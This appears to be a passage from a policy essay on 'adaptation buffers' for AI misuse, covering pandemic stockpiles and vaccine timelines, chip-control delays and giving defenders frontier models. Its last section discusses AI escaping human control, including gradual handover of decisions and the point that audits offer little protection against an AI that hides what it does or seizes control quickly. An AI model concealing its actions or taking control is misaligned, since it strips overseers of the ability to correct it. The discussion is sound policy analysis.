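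Masks and other protective equipment work even against viruses nobody has identified yet. Governments can buy them before an attack and store them for years. In early 2020, American officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion masks in a year, but the national stockpile held only about 1 percent of that. Factories could fill the gap within a buffer of a year or two if a government ordered enough masks, and reusable respirators would reduce the number needed.

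Vaccines are slower because researchers usually need to identify the virus first. For Covid-19, 326 days passed between the publication of the virus's genome and Britain's authorization of the first fully tested vaccine. A year later, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. In 2021, the G7 adopted a goal of having vaccines ready for use within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat, but manufacturers would still need time to make billions of doses.

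Even a vaccine that takes only 100 days to develop would come too late if nothing else slowed the virus. Suppose that 1,000 people have caught it by the time scientists publish its genome, and that cases double every three days. At that rate, total cases would exceed the world's population after 69 days, so the virus would run out of people to infect before the vaccine was ready. If masks, testing and other precautions stretched the doubling time to 14 days, the total after 100 days would be about 140,000, and a vaccine could still prevent nearly all of the harm. Governments therefore need both the vaccine and the precautions, and have to prepare them before the outbreak.

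Toner, who says she isn't an expert in biosecurity, gives examples of investments that would speed up the response, including antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, spare factory capacity for vaccines, and better systems for spotting outbreaks. Building factories and testing new drugs usually takes years. A delay of one or two years could be enough for masks and screening but probably not for the whole list, so the argument for a longer delay is stronger for biosecurity than for cyberattacks. Permanent control would also be most justified in biosecurity if defences never caught up.

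### Short buffers

A delay of only a few months seems too short for this strategy to work, since almost nobody can rebuild a health system or a power grid that quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan argue instead that if the delay is that short, governments should put most of their effort into resilience, because the capability will spread anyway. This is a good argument about priorities, but it doesn't show that resilience will be enough, because controls and defences could both be too slow.

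Toner accepts this possibility. She doesn't expect adaptation to work well if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and conflict between states. There may also be no buffer if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She claims only that using the available time well is a better plan than trying to deny access forever.

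Governments can do much of the preparation now, without knowing which AI capability will arrive next. They can stock masks, fund hospital security and rehearse restarting the grid. Work done early doesn't have to fit into the buffer. Under the assumptions used earlier to compare American and Chinese computing power, strict enforcement of chip rules would lengthen China's delay by three to six months. That would help with finishing projects already under way, but it wouldn't be enough for projects that haven't started.

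A delay could also become permanent if governments kept extending it because the defences weren't ready. To prevent this, they could decide at the start which defences would be enough and publish their progress toward them. Officials who missed the target would then have to explain why, and legislators could see whether the work needed more time or more money.

### Giving defenders the best models

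Leading companies' models are months ahead of those anyone can download, and defenders could use that lead. Bernardi and colleagues recommend that governments encourage companies to build AI for defense and give defenders access to it. A model that finds and fixes flaws faster than weaker models can exploit them would favor the defender. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest staged release, in which a company gradually gives more people access to a model and watches for problems.

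Toner cautions that such a lead helps only in some cases. A defensive model has to reach the right organizations, and their staff have to trust it and act on what it finds.

Access is also uneven. A bank can probably get an early version of the best model more easily than a rural hospital, and an American utility more easily than one in Kenya. Strict compute controls could make this worse by leaving most of the world dependent on a few companies for defensive AI, while attackers would need only one stolen or published model. Permanent control can therefore conflict with good defenses, unless the regime requires the companies it exempts to share their defensive tools.

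### AI that escapes human control

Toner limits her argument to people who misuse AI. Societies have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools, and adaptation buffers are a version of their usual response. Nobody has experience with machines that are more capable than people and don't do what people want, so she is much less confident that adaptation would work against them.

Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to one form of this danger, in which companies, governments and armies gradually hand important decisions to AI until people can no longer oversee them. Their suggested measures include requiring human approval, auditing decisions before acting on them, and removing harmful AI systems from positions of power. These could work against a gradual loss of control, because people would have time to notice and correct mistakes. The measures offer much less protection against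 an AI that hid what it was doing or took control quickly.

The case for restricting training is stronger for the danger of an AI taking permanent control than for terrorism, because a society can survive a first terrorist attack and improve its defenses, but would have no chance to do so after a permanent takeover. The most dangerous systems would also probably appear first in the largest data centers, which inspectors can find, so early controls could be much less intrusive than a search for small clusters.

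Those controls would still become harder to maintain as training got cheaper, and the arithmetic for a 50-year regime would apply to them too. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose is meant to prevent the "premature" creation of superintelligence, which implies that creating it might be safe later. If so, the agreement is also a delay used to build a defence, in this case knowledge of how to keep such a system under control. That knowledge would have to be ready before the agreement failed, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how long the research will take.
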